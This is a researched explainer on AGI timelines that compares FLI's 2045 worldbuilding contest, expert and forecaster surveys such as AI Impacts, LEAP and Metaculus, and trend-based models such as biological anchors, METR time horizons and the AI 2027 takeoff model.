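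In the Future of Life Institute's *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI's Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), Anna Yelizarova, one of the contest's organisers, says they chose 2045 because most listeners would still be alive then and could imagine it more easily than a distant world in which almost everything might be different. She calls the year "just a constraint to focus this exercise" and adds that the institute might choose a more distant one another time. Her colleague Anthony Aguirre says they didn't choose a nearer year because people who start from the present tend to imagine small changes to it, whereas jumping to 2045 forces them to accept that much will be different.

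The contest's format also limited how far ahead the timelines could extend. A full timeline to 2045 needed about 46 events, and a timeline to 2100 would have needed more than 150.

None of these reasons is about when AGI will arrive, and the contest page states that "worldbuilding is not prediction". The organisers hoped to find policies and institutions worth pursuing now. Aguirre describes a similar exercise the institute held in 2019, in which participants imagined AI assistants with a legal duty to act in their user's interest, like that of a doctor or lawyer. The idea led to two published papers, and its value does not depend on whether the imagined world comes about.

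### What the rules assumed

Under the first rule, AGI arrives no later than 2040. Yelizarova defines AGI for the contest as AI that is at least as good as a human at every task, a demanding standard. Many people who took AGI seriously in 2022 thought it was unlikely to arrive that early. Later that year, the philanthropic Future Fund put the chance of AGI by 1 January 2043 at 20%.

The remaining rules require that humanity has survived AGI and kept it under control. They also require that the transition has been slow enough for today's leading powers to remain in place, and for AI to be changing one industry after another instead of all at once.

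A rough calculation puts the chance of the whole combination at about 3%. It multiplies the 20% chance of AGI by 2043, an 85% chance of avoiding an AGI disaster, and a chance of about 20% that the transition would last more than 60 months. The 85% follows from the Future Fund's 15% chance that AGI, if developed by 2070, would lead to human extinction or a drastic loss of humanity's potential because people lost control of it. The figure for a slow transition comes from a Metaculus forecast that one of the organisers cited when defending the rules. These figures use different definitions and are not independent, so the true value could be several times higher or lower. The calculation also leaves out wars and other catastrophes.

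An unlikely scenario can still suit an exercise of this kind. In a note added to its announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, the Future of Life Institute explained that the rules were assumptions, meant to make participants work out how to avoid wars, catastrophes and upsets in the balance of power as AGI arrives.

If AGI arrived early, the first rule would be easier to satisfy and the others harder. For example, if AGI arrived in 2028, it would have existed for 17 years by 2045. That meets the requirement of "at least five years", but an entrant would have to explain why the United States, the European Union and China were still balancing one another after that long.

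### AGI in a recognisable world

Aguirre acknowledges "a little bit of tension" in the organisers' rules between the power of AGI and a world that still resembles the present one. He thought resolving it was part of the entrants' job, because they had to explain which events and institutions had kept AGI under control and prevented it from changing the world beyond recognition.

Some readers of the announcement thought nobody could resolve it. One expected superintelligence within a couple of years of AGI and a singularity at about the same time, and concluded that no story could both be plausible and follow the rules. Another objected that even a slow transition would disrupt international politics and transform many industries at once.

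A third commenter replied that the rules could fit a slow transition, depending on what counts as AGI. People who expect a slow transition often define it as world output doubling over eight years before it ever doubles in two. An eight-year doubling means average growth of about 9% a year, which the commenter put at roughly twice the rate at the time. If growth reaches 9% halfway through that doubling, and the AI in use at that point counts as AGI, then four years of the first doubling remain, followed by two years for the next, so more than six years pass before a singularity. A story set five years after AGI would then take place in a fast-growing but still recognisable economy.

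The arithmetic is correct, but the argument depends on a lenient definition of AGI. Yelizarova's definition requires machines to be at least as good as humans at every task. Such machines could also do AI research, so growth of only 9% would be harder to explain.

The organiser who cited Metaculus conceded that the rules were "arguably a bit conservative" about how much AGI would change the world. The organisers wanted a scenario that was interesting but not too interesting. They kept much of the world as it is so that entrants could vary one thing at a time, and did not claim that this was the most probable outcome. They planned to try more radical assumptions later.

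Three years before *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo raised a more practical objection in the same discussion. He accepted that the imagined future should be good, but argued that how well things go depends partly on facts nobody can choose, such as how hard it is to make AI safe or how quickly it improves after AGI. Entrants who had to reach a good ending would be tempted to assume that these facts are favorable, and anyone who based policy on their stories would be preparing for an easier problem than the real one.

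Kokotajlo compared the contest to asking people in January 2020 for optimistic stories about COVID. Writers would imagine a less deadly virus, better masks and wider compliance with lockdowns. A government that relied on the stories might then impose lockdowns that damaged the economy but were too weak to control the disease. He suggested asking entrants to keep such background facts realistic and reach the good outcome through people's actions, however difficult.

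An organiser agreed that success through human choices was more useful to study than success through luck, and offered to consider changing the rules. One finalist later admitted that his story made adopting prediction markets and other new institutions look effortless, although he thought it very unlikely to happen. Kokotajlo's objection would apply equally to a contest set in 2035 or 2060. Choosing the year arbitrarily does little harm in such an exercise, but doing the same with assumptions about how hard the problem is can mislead people who use the results.

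Two of the prize-winning teams dealt with the tension in opposite ways. Researchers from two Cambridge centres won a second prize for *Meraki*, which CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) summarizes. In their world, AGI arrived in 2040, the latest year the rules allowed. A network of AI systems called Cores now coordinates much of society, but most people rarely notice them and deal with friendlier machines that work as teachers, doctors and diplomats. A new United Nations agency checks that the Cores take account of different cultures and values. The team attributes the safe arrival of AGI mainly to a vast increase in funding for AI safety research from the late 2020s.

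*Hall of Mirrors*, which won a third prize, meets the rule that AGI has existed for five years but gives AGI almost no influence. The Future of Life Institute's *Imagine A World* (2023) describes its setting as one where narrower AI systems transform daily life and divide people into separate media bubbles, while DeepMind keeps the world's only AGI in quarantine and monitors even the people who listen to the AGI's music.

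Michael Vassar, the main writer of *Hall of Mirrors*, did not expect its timeline to come true. In an interview for the same podcast series, the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine*, he says his best guess is that AGI will progress much more slowly than in the story, and that humanity will survive because of this. He calls it "extremely contrived" for AGI to develop even as fast as it does in the story and for people still to handle it carefully enough to have more than a fraction of a percent chance of survival.

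### Closer horizons for AI

Some exercises about AI use a nearer year. The Foresight Institute, another non-profit, ran its own 2045 worldbuilding challenge, whose winners discuss their entry in the institute's *Existential Hope Worldbuilding*. But it also created an online course with the Future of Life Institute, and in its *Worldbuilding for a Hopeful AI Future* it invites people to submit optimistic visions of 2035.

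The International AI Safety Report, which independent experts write for governments, looks ahead only to 2030. This short horizon suits a report meant to inform decisions about rules and safeguards for systems that companies are already building or planning. It also lets experts start from existing data centres and extend recent trends by only a few years. They could not extend those trends to 2045 with much confidence, because spending on computing power cannot keep growing so fast.

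Thirty-year reports such as *Global Strategic Trends* can draw on changes that are slower and better understood than those in AI. Everyone who will be over 31 in 2045 had already been born when the ministry published the fifth edition in 2014, so analysts could estimate fairly closely how many older people there would be in 2045. Nobody has comparable information about the AI systems of 2045.

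## What years do surveys of experts and forecasters give?

Many expert estimates fall near the middle of the century. AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042, and a panel of experts surveyed in spring 2026 gave a median of 2050 for AGI. These years are close to Kurzweil's 2045, but they combine the opinions of hundreds of people, and changing the question can shift them by decades.

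### How AI Impacts gets a year from its survey

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It invites people who have recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. According to its *FAQ* on methods, it expanded from two such venues to six in 2023. For the latest round, Portfolio reports, it wrote to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 responses.

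The sample therefore represents researchers who publish, not everyone with expert knowledge of AI. The survey team thinks it probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which have published less and less at these venues. A low response rate could also distort the results if people with strong views were more likely to reply. In 2023 the team checked for this and found that most groups responded at similar rates, but it could only compare groups by known characteristics.

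Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Impacts Survey* (2023) reproduces the full definition of HLMI. Respondents must ignore aspects of a task for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted on a jury, and consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. They must also assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so their dates depend on that assumption. Mowshowitz calls the definition a very high bar because it covers every task, physical and intellectual.

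AI Impacts asks about the timing of HLMI in two ways. Some respondents are given a probability, such as 50%, and name the date by which HLMI is that likely to exist. Others are given a date and estimate the chance that HLMI will exist by then. Either way, each person's answers yield three pairs of a date and a probability.

Each response about HLMI gives only three points of a forecast, so AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) fits a gamma distribution to each of 1,714 responses. A gamma distribution gives no probability to the past and can have a long right tail. It has only two parameters, shape and scale, so it usually cannot pass exactly through all three points, and the project uses the closest fit. The project then averages the respondents' cumulative probabilities for each year and finds the year in which the average reaches 50%.

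Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fitted curves of three researchers give these chances of HLMI:

| | By 2035 | By 2045 | By 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher A | 60% | 84% | 96% |
| Researcher B | 10% | 36% | 60% |
| Researcher C | 2% | 6% | 15% |
| Average | 24% | 42% | 57% |

The average probability reaches 50% in about 2053. Averaging the researchers' median years would give a different result, one that would depend heavily on how late C's median was. If C decided that HLMI was impossible, C would have no median year, but the year when the average probability reaches 50% would move by only four or five years.

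The people who expect HLMI soonest account for most of the probability in the early years of the average curve. In the example, the group's chance for 2035 is 24%, although two of the three researchers put it at 10% or less. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, gives HLMI a 10% chance of existing by 2027. That result could come from most respondents giving figures near 10%, or from a minority who thought HLMI likely by then while almost everyone else ruled it out.

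Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that other analysts could fit the curves and combine them differently. In the example, using the median of the three probabilities instead of their mean would move the 50% year only slightly, to about 2054, but would cut the chance of HLMI by 2035 from 24% to 10%.

The choice of curve matters most for distant dates. If a respondent still thinks the chance of HLMI is small at the latest date on the form, the year it reaches 50% comes from the curve, not from the respondent's answers. A gamma distribution also approaches 100% over time, so it cannot represent somebody who thinks HLMI may never exist.

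### How the date has moved

The table gives the years in which the combined forecasts reached 50%. AI Impacts' page for the latest round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, lists the numbers of respondents.

| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

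(Portfolio's article gives 2059 instead of 2060 for HLMI in 2022.)

In 2016 researchers expected HLMI in 45 years, and by the end of 2024 they expected it in 18. The passage of time accounts for 8 years of that 27-year difference, and changed forecasts account for the other 19. Almost all of the change in forecasts happened after 2022. The biggest drop, 13 years, came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that AI Impacts calls "an eventful fourteen months" and that included the launch of ChatGPT.

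AI Impacts also began inviting authors from four more venues in 2023, so the respondents in the two surveys were not strictly comparable. But it invited authors from six venues again in 2024, and the predicted date was another five years earlier.

The 2042 date was already 21 months old when AI Impacts published it in September 2026.

When estimates keep moving in the same direction, forecasters may be adjusting too slowly. If they can tell that next year's estimate will be earlier, they should move this year's estimate now. Two drops in a row don't prove that the researchers adjusted too slowly, because both could be responses to genuine surprises. Still, researchers might not give 2042 if they were asked today.

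In an older survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a short version of which appeared in 2014, the median respondent gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. That survey used the lenient definition of HLMI. In 2023, AI Impacts' respondents gave about the same date for a 50% chance under the strict definition, so expectations moved earlier by more than the dates alone suggest.

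### Why tasks and occupations get such different dates

Occupations consist of tasks, so their full automation should become possible no later than HLMI. But respondents put it 104 years after HLMI in the 2022 survey, 69 years after in 2023, and 56 years after in 2024.

The gap was much smaller at the early end of the 2023 forecast, which gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and full automation the same chance by 2037. The probability of HLMI then rose to 50% over the next 20 years, while the probability of full automation took 79 years to rise as much.

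On such a flat curve, a modest difference in probability produces a large difference in the date. At those average rates, if everybody raised their estimate by ten points, the HLMI date would move about five years earlier and the full-automation date about 20 years earlier. The 48-year fall in the full-automation date between 2022 and 2023 therefore reflects a smaller change in opinion than it seems to.

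The flat curve explains only part of the contradiction. Respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, but a straight line between the two published points for full automation gives only about 15% for the same year. The real curve probably rises faster at first, but even 25% would be half the HLMI figure. A likely reason is that the questions bring different things to mind. "Every task" may suggest a series of tests that machines pass one after another, while "every occupation" may suggest nurses, electricians and judges, along with all the unwritten parts of their work.

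The form of the question affects the date even when the definition stays the same. Sarma and colleagues report that framing alone can shift an estimate by 10 to 15 years. AI Impacts' two ways of asking should in principle produce the same curve, because "50% by 2050" means the same thing whether the respondent supplied the year or the probability. But people who have never worked out a full distribution have to make up part of the answer on the spot, and they can start from the number given in the question.

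Adamczewski handles the contradiction by pooling the answers about tasks and occupations. The combined forecast from the 2023 survey gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, whereas the HLMI result alone gives a 50% chance by 2047. The wide range represents the survey's findings more fairly than the date from either question alone, though pooling does not show which answer the researchers would give if they noticed the conflict.

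### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. Every month it surveys AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters, people with top records in tournaments on short-range questions. Using a standing panel, rather than inviting new respondents to each survey, lets the institute see whether the same people have changed their minds.

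The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers collected from 20 April to 11 May 2026. For this round, AGI meant a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, could outperform a 90th-percentile professional by 2025 standards on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system also had to cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A footnote instead describes the threshold as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

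Panelists estimated the chance that more than half of LEAP panelists would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed, and the year this would happen if it did. This provides a way to settle the question, but it can make the date later than when a company builds AGI, because a majority must first recognise it.

The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100. Assuming agreement before 2100, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

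News reports can easily turn this into "experts expect AGI by 2050". But the 50% chance by 2050 applies only to the 80% of cases in which AGI arrives this century, so the overall chance is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The same calculation gives the rest of the experts' forecast:

| By | If AGI comes before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

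The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065. The unconditional median is therefore around 2057 or 2058. Linear interpolation between the published points gives an overall chance of about 31% by 2045. These figures are approximate because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. For superforecasters, the same calculation gives an overall chance of about 40% by 2047.

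The medians conceal a lot of disagreement. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that, across all their questions, roughly half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from differences between experts. The panel would therefore not reach agreement just by each expert thinking more carefully about the range of possibilities.

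Panelists also expect large effects from AI that falls short of their AGI definition. The institute asked them to place AI in 2040 on statistician Nate Silver's scale of technologies' impact on society. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would rank at least as high as agriculture, which the scale calls a "technology of the millennium". That is well above the 20% overall chance of AGI by 2039, although the 35% is an average and the 20% comes from medians.

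The panel has also come to expect a greater impact. Among people who answered in both the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, superforecasters' expected rating rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. Credit cards are at level 7 and electricity is at level 8, so the changes are noticeable but don't mean the panel now thinks AGI is imminent.

### Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has one question on "weakly general AI" and another on the "first general AI system". For each, users forecast when somebody will publicly announce a single system that can pass a fixed set of tests. The tests for weakly general AI include a Turing test, a mathematics section from the SAT (an American university admission exam) and the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Those for the first general AI system include a longer Turing test with judges who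 try to expose the machine, exams in many subjects, programming problems and assembling a complicated model car with a robot.

Timelines on Metaculus have shortened even more than those in the researcher surveys. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts based on such tests moved from 50 years away to five years away, counting from 2025, even where the tests included robotics. On 26 July 2026, the Metaculus forecasts were 23 August 2028 for weakly general AI (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the stronger version (about 1,900).

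These dates are much earlier than LEAP's, but the tests are also much narrower. A system could pass every exam on Metaculus's list and still be unable to run an audit or manage a building project. LEAP's AGI would have to do nearly all of the non-physical work in both jobs better than most professionals. However, Metaculus requires a robot and LEAP does not.

Fixed tests can also cause delays, because somebody has to run all of them on one system, and the developers of a new model may have no reason to test it on a decades-old video game. The forecast date for weakly general AI therefore depends partly on when forecasters expect somebody to run the tests.

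### How much of the disagreement is about definitions?

Two articles that give 2050 and 2027 may be reporting different statistics. The LEAP figures are medians, but in *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) used the single year they then considered most likely. Comparing medians usually narrows the gap by only a few years.

Looser definitions bring dates forward much more. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a poll by the news site Cybernews, conducted between 1 and 9 October 2026, of 103 researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI. AGI here meant a system that could do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks unlike those in its training. The system did not have to cover every occupation, and 22.3% of the researchers said AGI already existed. Another 24.3%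 expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years.

The poll is small, and its respondents may have differed from AI Impacts' in other ways besides being asked a different question. They may also have had different ideas of how much still needs to be invented. Although 66% thought AGI existed or would arrive within five years, 52.4% said it required a fundamental breakthrough. At least 18% of respondents must have given both answers, which means they either expect a breakthrough within five years or think one has already happened.

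If definitions explained most of the disagreement, stricter ones would consistently get later dates. They do not:

| Who, and when | What the AI must do | Year of 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | Match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | Pass a fixed set of tests, including robotics | 2032 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
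| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | Outperform most professionals at nearly all non-physical work | About 2057 |

The AI researchers' definition includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people. LEAP's leaves out physical work and allows AI to cost five times as much. Machines that met the researchers' definition would almost certainly be capable enough to meet LEAP's, yet LEAP's experts gave a later date, even though they answered after 16 more months of progress. The requirement that a majority of panelists agree might explain a few years of the gap. The rest must come from differences in who was asked, how the question was put or how the organisers combined the answers.

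Kokotajlo's forecast is an even clearer case of a gap that definitions cannot explain. He made it within months of the LEAP survey, and his median was more than 25 years earlier than LEAP's unconditional median, even though his definition was more demanding. It required AI to match the very best experts, while LEAP's required it to beat the 90th percentile.

Another forecast with a definition similar to LEAP's falls between them. In *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. LEAP's experts give only about a 31% chance by 2045.

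Alexander gives a 50% chance that fewer than ten years will pass between AI being able to do 90% of such jobs and actually doing half of them. Adding ten years to 2034 gives 2044, though medians do not add exactly. So even his rough date for widespread use is earlier than LEAP's date for a system that only has to be on the market.

The remaining disagreement is about how quickly current progress will lead to AI that can do everything. One common measure of progress is METR's task time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for the tasks an AI system completes at a stated success rate. LEAP's median expert expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030. The same panel's date for AGI is 20 years later, even assuming AGI arrives this century, which implies that experts expect AI to take much longer to progress from a day's programming to the whole range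 of office and professional work.

Alexander, by contrast, thinks time horizons are growing fast enough to pass human level near the early end of his range, and that abilities that are harder to measure, such as awareness of a situation, seem to be improving about as fast. He would expect later dates if AI struggled to learn continuously on the job or had weaknesses that showed only once its present ones were gone. The probability he gives to dates after 2045 mostly reflects the possibility that he is wrong about something fundamental.

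Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines. A survey's date therefore depends heavily on who is asked. People who believe AGI is close have more reason to make forecasting it their career, while superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were settled within a few years, mostly about politics and economics. Neither group has a record of dating an event like AGI. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) finds that superforecasters underestimated recent AI progress more than AI experts did.

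## How do forecasting models turn trends into a year?

Some forecasters calculate a year instead of asking people for one. They choose a quantity that has been growing steadily, decide how much of it AGI would require, and work out when the trend will reach that level. If the quantity is now P, AGI requires R, and the quantity doubles every D months, the wait in months is

D × log₂(R/P)

Forecasters can measure P and D, at least roughly, but nobody can measure R until AGI exists, so every such model contains a guess at R. Kurzweil's calculation had this form, with computing power per dollar as the quantity. Later forecasters have used the computation used to train an AI system, the length of the tasks AI can complete, and how much AI speeds up programmers.

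### Biological anchors

The best-known model of the early 2020s came from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors". Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to *train* a system with human abilities, whereas Kurzweil had estimated how much computing a brain does. She also estimated when somebody would be able and willing to pay for that training. She was forecasting transformative AI, meaning AI that brings about a change at least as large as the Industrial Revolution.

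Training computation is the total number of arithmetic operations used to create a model. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations. Cotra couldn't directly determine the figure for transformative AI, so she based several estimates, called anchors, on biology. One anchor started from the computing capacity of the human brain, and another from all the computation that animal brains had performed during evolution. She also varied the length of the tasks the system would have to plan for, from seconds to years, because learning from longer tasks takes more computation. She then weighted and combined the anchors.

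Cotra estimated when developers would reach the requirement by multiplying three trends: rising spending on training, the falling price of computation, and better algorithms that achieve the same results with fewer operations. The product is growth in "effective compute". Her median was near 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's 2026 review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, traces the late date mainly to an underestimate of algorithmic progress. It draws on John Crox's comparison of the model's assumptions with data from Epoch AI. Cotra had predicted the growth in spending and the fall in prices fairly well, but she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the measured figure was about 200%. With some smaller errors in the same direction, this meant that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold.

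Suppose transformative AI needs 10³⁵ operations, roughly a trillion times as many as GPT-3. If computing grows 3.6-fold a year, developers would reach that level about 22 years after GPT-3, around 2042. If it grows 10.7-fold a year, they would reach it in less than 12 years, around 2032. These dates only illustrate the effect of the growth rate, since Cotra's model spread its probability over many possible requirements.

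Cotra's figure for algorithms came mostly from a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. The requirement halved about every 16 months, a gain of 68% a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test but not for a system that nobody has built. This adjustment accounts for roughly a third of the error in her figure, and the study accounts for the rest. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model.

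The anchors attracted the most ridicule but affected the estimate less than the growth rate did. According to the review, the estimate barely changes if the only anchor kept is the human brain with a planning horizon of hours to days. A tenfold error in the requirement shifts the date by less than two years even at the slower growth rate, whereas an error in the growth rate compounds every year.

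Some critics came close to identifying the real problem at the time. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the model, though elaborate, mostly rested on an assumption that computer chips would keep improving, and added briefly that its figure for algorithms came from one paper about image recognition. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems, objected that Cotra had entered key growth rates as single numbers instead of ranges, which made the result look too certain. Her model gave less than a 10% chance of dates as early as today's typical forecasts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of AI, expected a new kind of AI to make the calculation irrelevant, which has not happened yet.

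In 2023 Tom Davidson extended the model to include AI that speeds up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When Crox put Epoch AI's measurements into Davidson's version, the result was 2030. The review counts this as a success for the method because 2030 matches current expectations, but agreement with other forecasts is weak evidence. Measurements since 2020 have tested the model's growth rates, but nobody can test its estimate of what transformative AI requires until such AI exists.

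### METR's task time horizon

METR's method does not need an estimate of the brain. The group collects tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people doing them. It then has an AI system attempt the same tasks and fits an S-shaped curve to the results, with the chance of success falling as tasks get longer. A simple curve of this kind is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon (the task length at which the success rate is 50%), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A system with a 16-hour horizon completes half of the tasks that take people 16 hours, though it may finish them in minutes.

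For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, METR reported a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure longer horizons. Growing from 16 hours to a work-month of 167 hours takes log₂(167/16), or 3.4 doublings, and growing to a work-year of 2,000 hours takes 7. The table's dates start from mid-March 2026 and use three doubling times: 89 days (METR's rate since 2024), four months (adopted by Kokotajlo in April), and seven months (METR's older long-run rate).

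| Doubling time | Work-month | Work-year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months (January 2027) | 20 months (November 2027) |
| 4 months | 14 months (May 2027) | 28 months (July 2028) |
| 7 months | 24 months (March 2028) | 49 months (April 2030) |

The choice of which years to fit shifts the predicted date for work-year-long tasks by more than two years. Once a forecaster has chosen a period, the precision of the fit hardly matters. Changing the doubling time from 4 to 4.5 months delays the date by three and a half months. The success rate, the threshold and the limits of the test can each matter much more.

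An employer would rarely accept work that fails half the time. The 80% horizon for Mythos Preview was about four hours, a quarter of the 50% horizon, so every date for 80% success comes two doublings later than in the table. With β equal to 1, the curve fits both figures and implies a horizon of about ten minutes at 99% success. Reaching a work-year horizon at 99% would take nearly seven more doublings than at 50%, which adds over two years at four months per doubling.

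Nobody knows which time horizon would amount to AGI, or even to full automation of programming. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Kokotajlo asks whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough or whether it would have to be 100 years. The longer horizon is 1,200 times the shorter one, a gap of about ten doublings. Closing it would take about three and a half years if the horizon doubles every four months, or six years if it doubles every seven.

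There may be no finite threshold. An AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, so the AI Futures Project argues that the doublings must eventually get shorter. Suppose, with an invented figure, that the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon would then reach a work-year after 21 months instead of 28, and would become infinite after 40 months, in July 2029. If every doubling took four months, the horizon would never become infinite. Existing data are not enough to tell which curve is right. The trend steepened in 2024, but in December 2025 Kokotajlo thought it more likely that this was because companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and that they could not keep expanding it at that pace.

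The test also has technical flaws. METR tended to have more skilled people time the longer tasks, which distorts the scale. A system that gets better at some tasks can end up with a shorter horizon because of how the curve is fitted to the results. Tasks also become exponentially more expensive to build and time as they get longer, and Kokotajlo feared that METR would have practically given up measuring horizons by 2027, when people would most need to know whether the trend was bending upwards.

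Forecasters can estimate time horizons too long for the test to measure by using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. A rise of about five points on the index has corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon. The index has risen by about 15 points a year, which also implies that the horizon doubles about every four months. But the estimate assumes that the relationship found in older models still holds for models that nobody has tested on longer tasks.

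The most direct challenge comes from data on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), Ramez Naam uses figures from OpenAI and Google on how often their AI completes tasks for their own researchers. The 80% horizon was about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Horizons estimated from the ECI were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Naam suggests that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and notes that an expert can sometimes do a METR task ten times faster than the generally skilled people who set its official length.

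A constant 33-fold gap would mean about five more doublings, a delay of 20 months at the four-month rate. Naam claims that the gap is also growing, because OpenAI's real-work horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend. If that continues, the doubling time is wrong as well as the starting point. However, staff may give a better model tasks that are harder for their length, which would hide some of its improvement. Naam acknowledges that *AI 2027* anticipated a gap between benchmark tasks and real work.

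### The model behind *AI 2027*

Extrapolating a trend doesn't account for the possibility that AI will speed up the research that makes it better. The AI Futures Project tries to model this feedback. Its current model simulates a leading AI company, starting with forecasts of its computing power and human staff, which determine how fast it improves its software. Better software raises effective compute, so AI can do more of the research and speed up the next improvements. The project runs the simulation many times with different assumptions to get a distribution of dates.

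The simulated company first builds an automated coder, meaning AI so useful for programming that the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. The original version of the model estimated the date of this milestone by extrapolating METR's time horizon to a chosen threshold. An automated coder can set up experiments very quickly, but the company has limited computing power to run them, and people still decide which ones are worth running.

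In the model, that second skill is "research taste", which includes choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. An AI that also matches the best human researcher in taste is a superhuman AI researcher. From then on in the simulation, AI improves AI without human help, first reaching TED-AI, which matches top experts at virtually everything, and then superintelligence.

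Whether this turns into an explosion depends on two opposing effects. Good ideas become harder to find, so each improvement takes more research than the last, but each improvement also makes the AI a better researcher. The ratio b measures the balance between these effects. It is the time each doubling of research speed takes, divided by the time the previous doubling took.

Suppose the first doubling takes a year. With b at 0.7, roughly the value in the original *AI 2027* model, ten doublings take a little over three years, and infinitely many would fit into three years and four months. With b at 1.2, ten doublings take 26 years. The current model has a median b of 1.2 when better research taste is the only source of improvement, though b is below 1 in 38% of the simulations. Progress in the full model is faster than in this example because computing power also grows, but a modest change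 in b can still turn an intelligence explosion within a few years into a process lasting decades. Nobody has observed AI research without human researchers.

The authors say that only some of the model's assumptions rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. They estimate the step from skill at AI research to general ability only very roughly, so the model's dates for TED-AI are less reliable than its dates for an automated coder. They also adjust the output by judgement. In December 2025 Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. His 80% interval ran from mid-2027 to 2085.

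### How the medians moved

In the *AI 2027* scenario, the leading company starts using superhuman coders widely in March 2027. A superhuman coder can do any programming task that the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. This is a slightly higher bar than an automated coder. Scott Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* treating the story as an 80th-percentile fast outcome, because the authors' median forecasts were later.

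| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 | – |
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | – | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

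The last two rows concern a harder milestone than the two above them, so after April the dates moved earlier by more than the years alone suggest. The forecasts from August onwards also assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. It was unclear whether the previous forecasts allowed for a deliberate slowdown.

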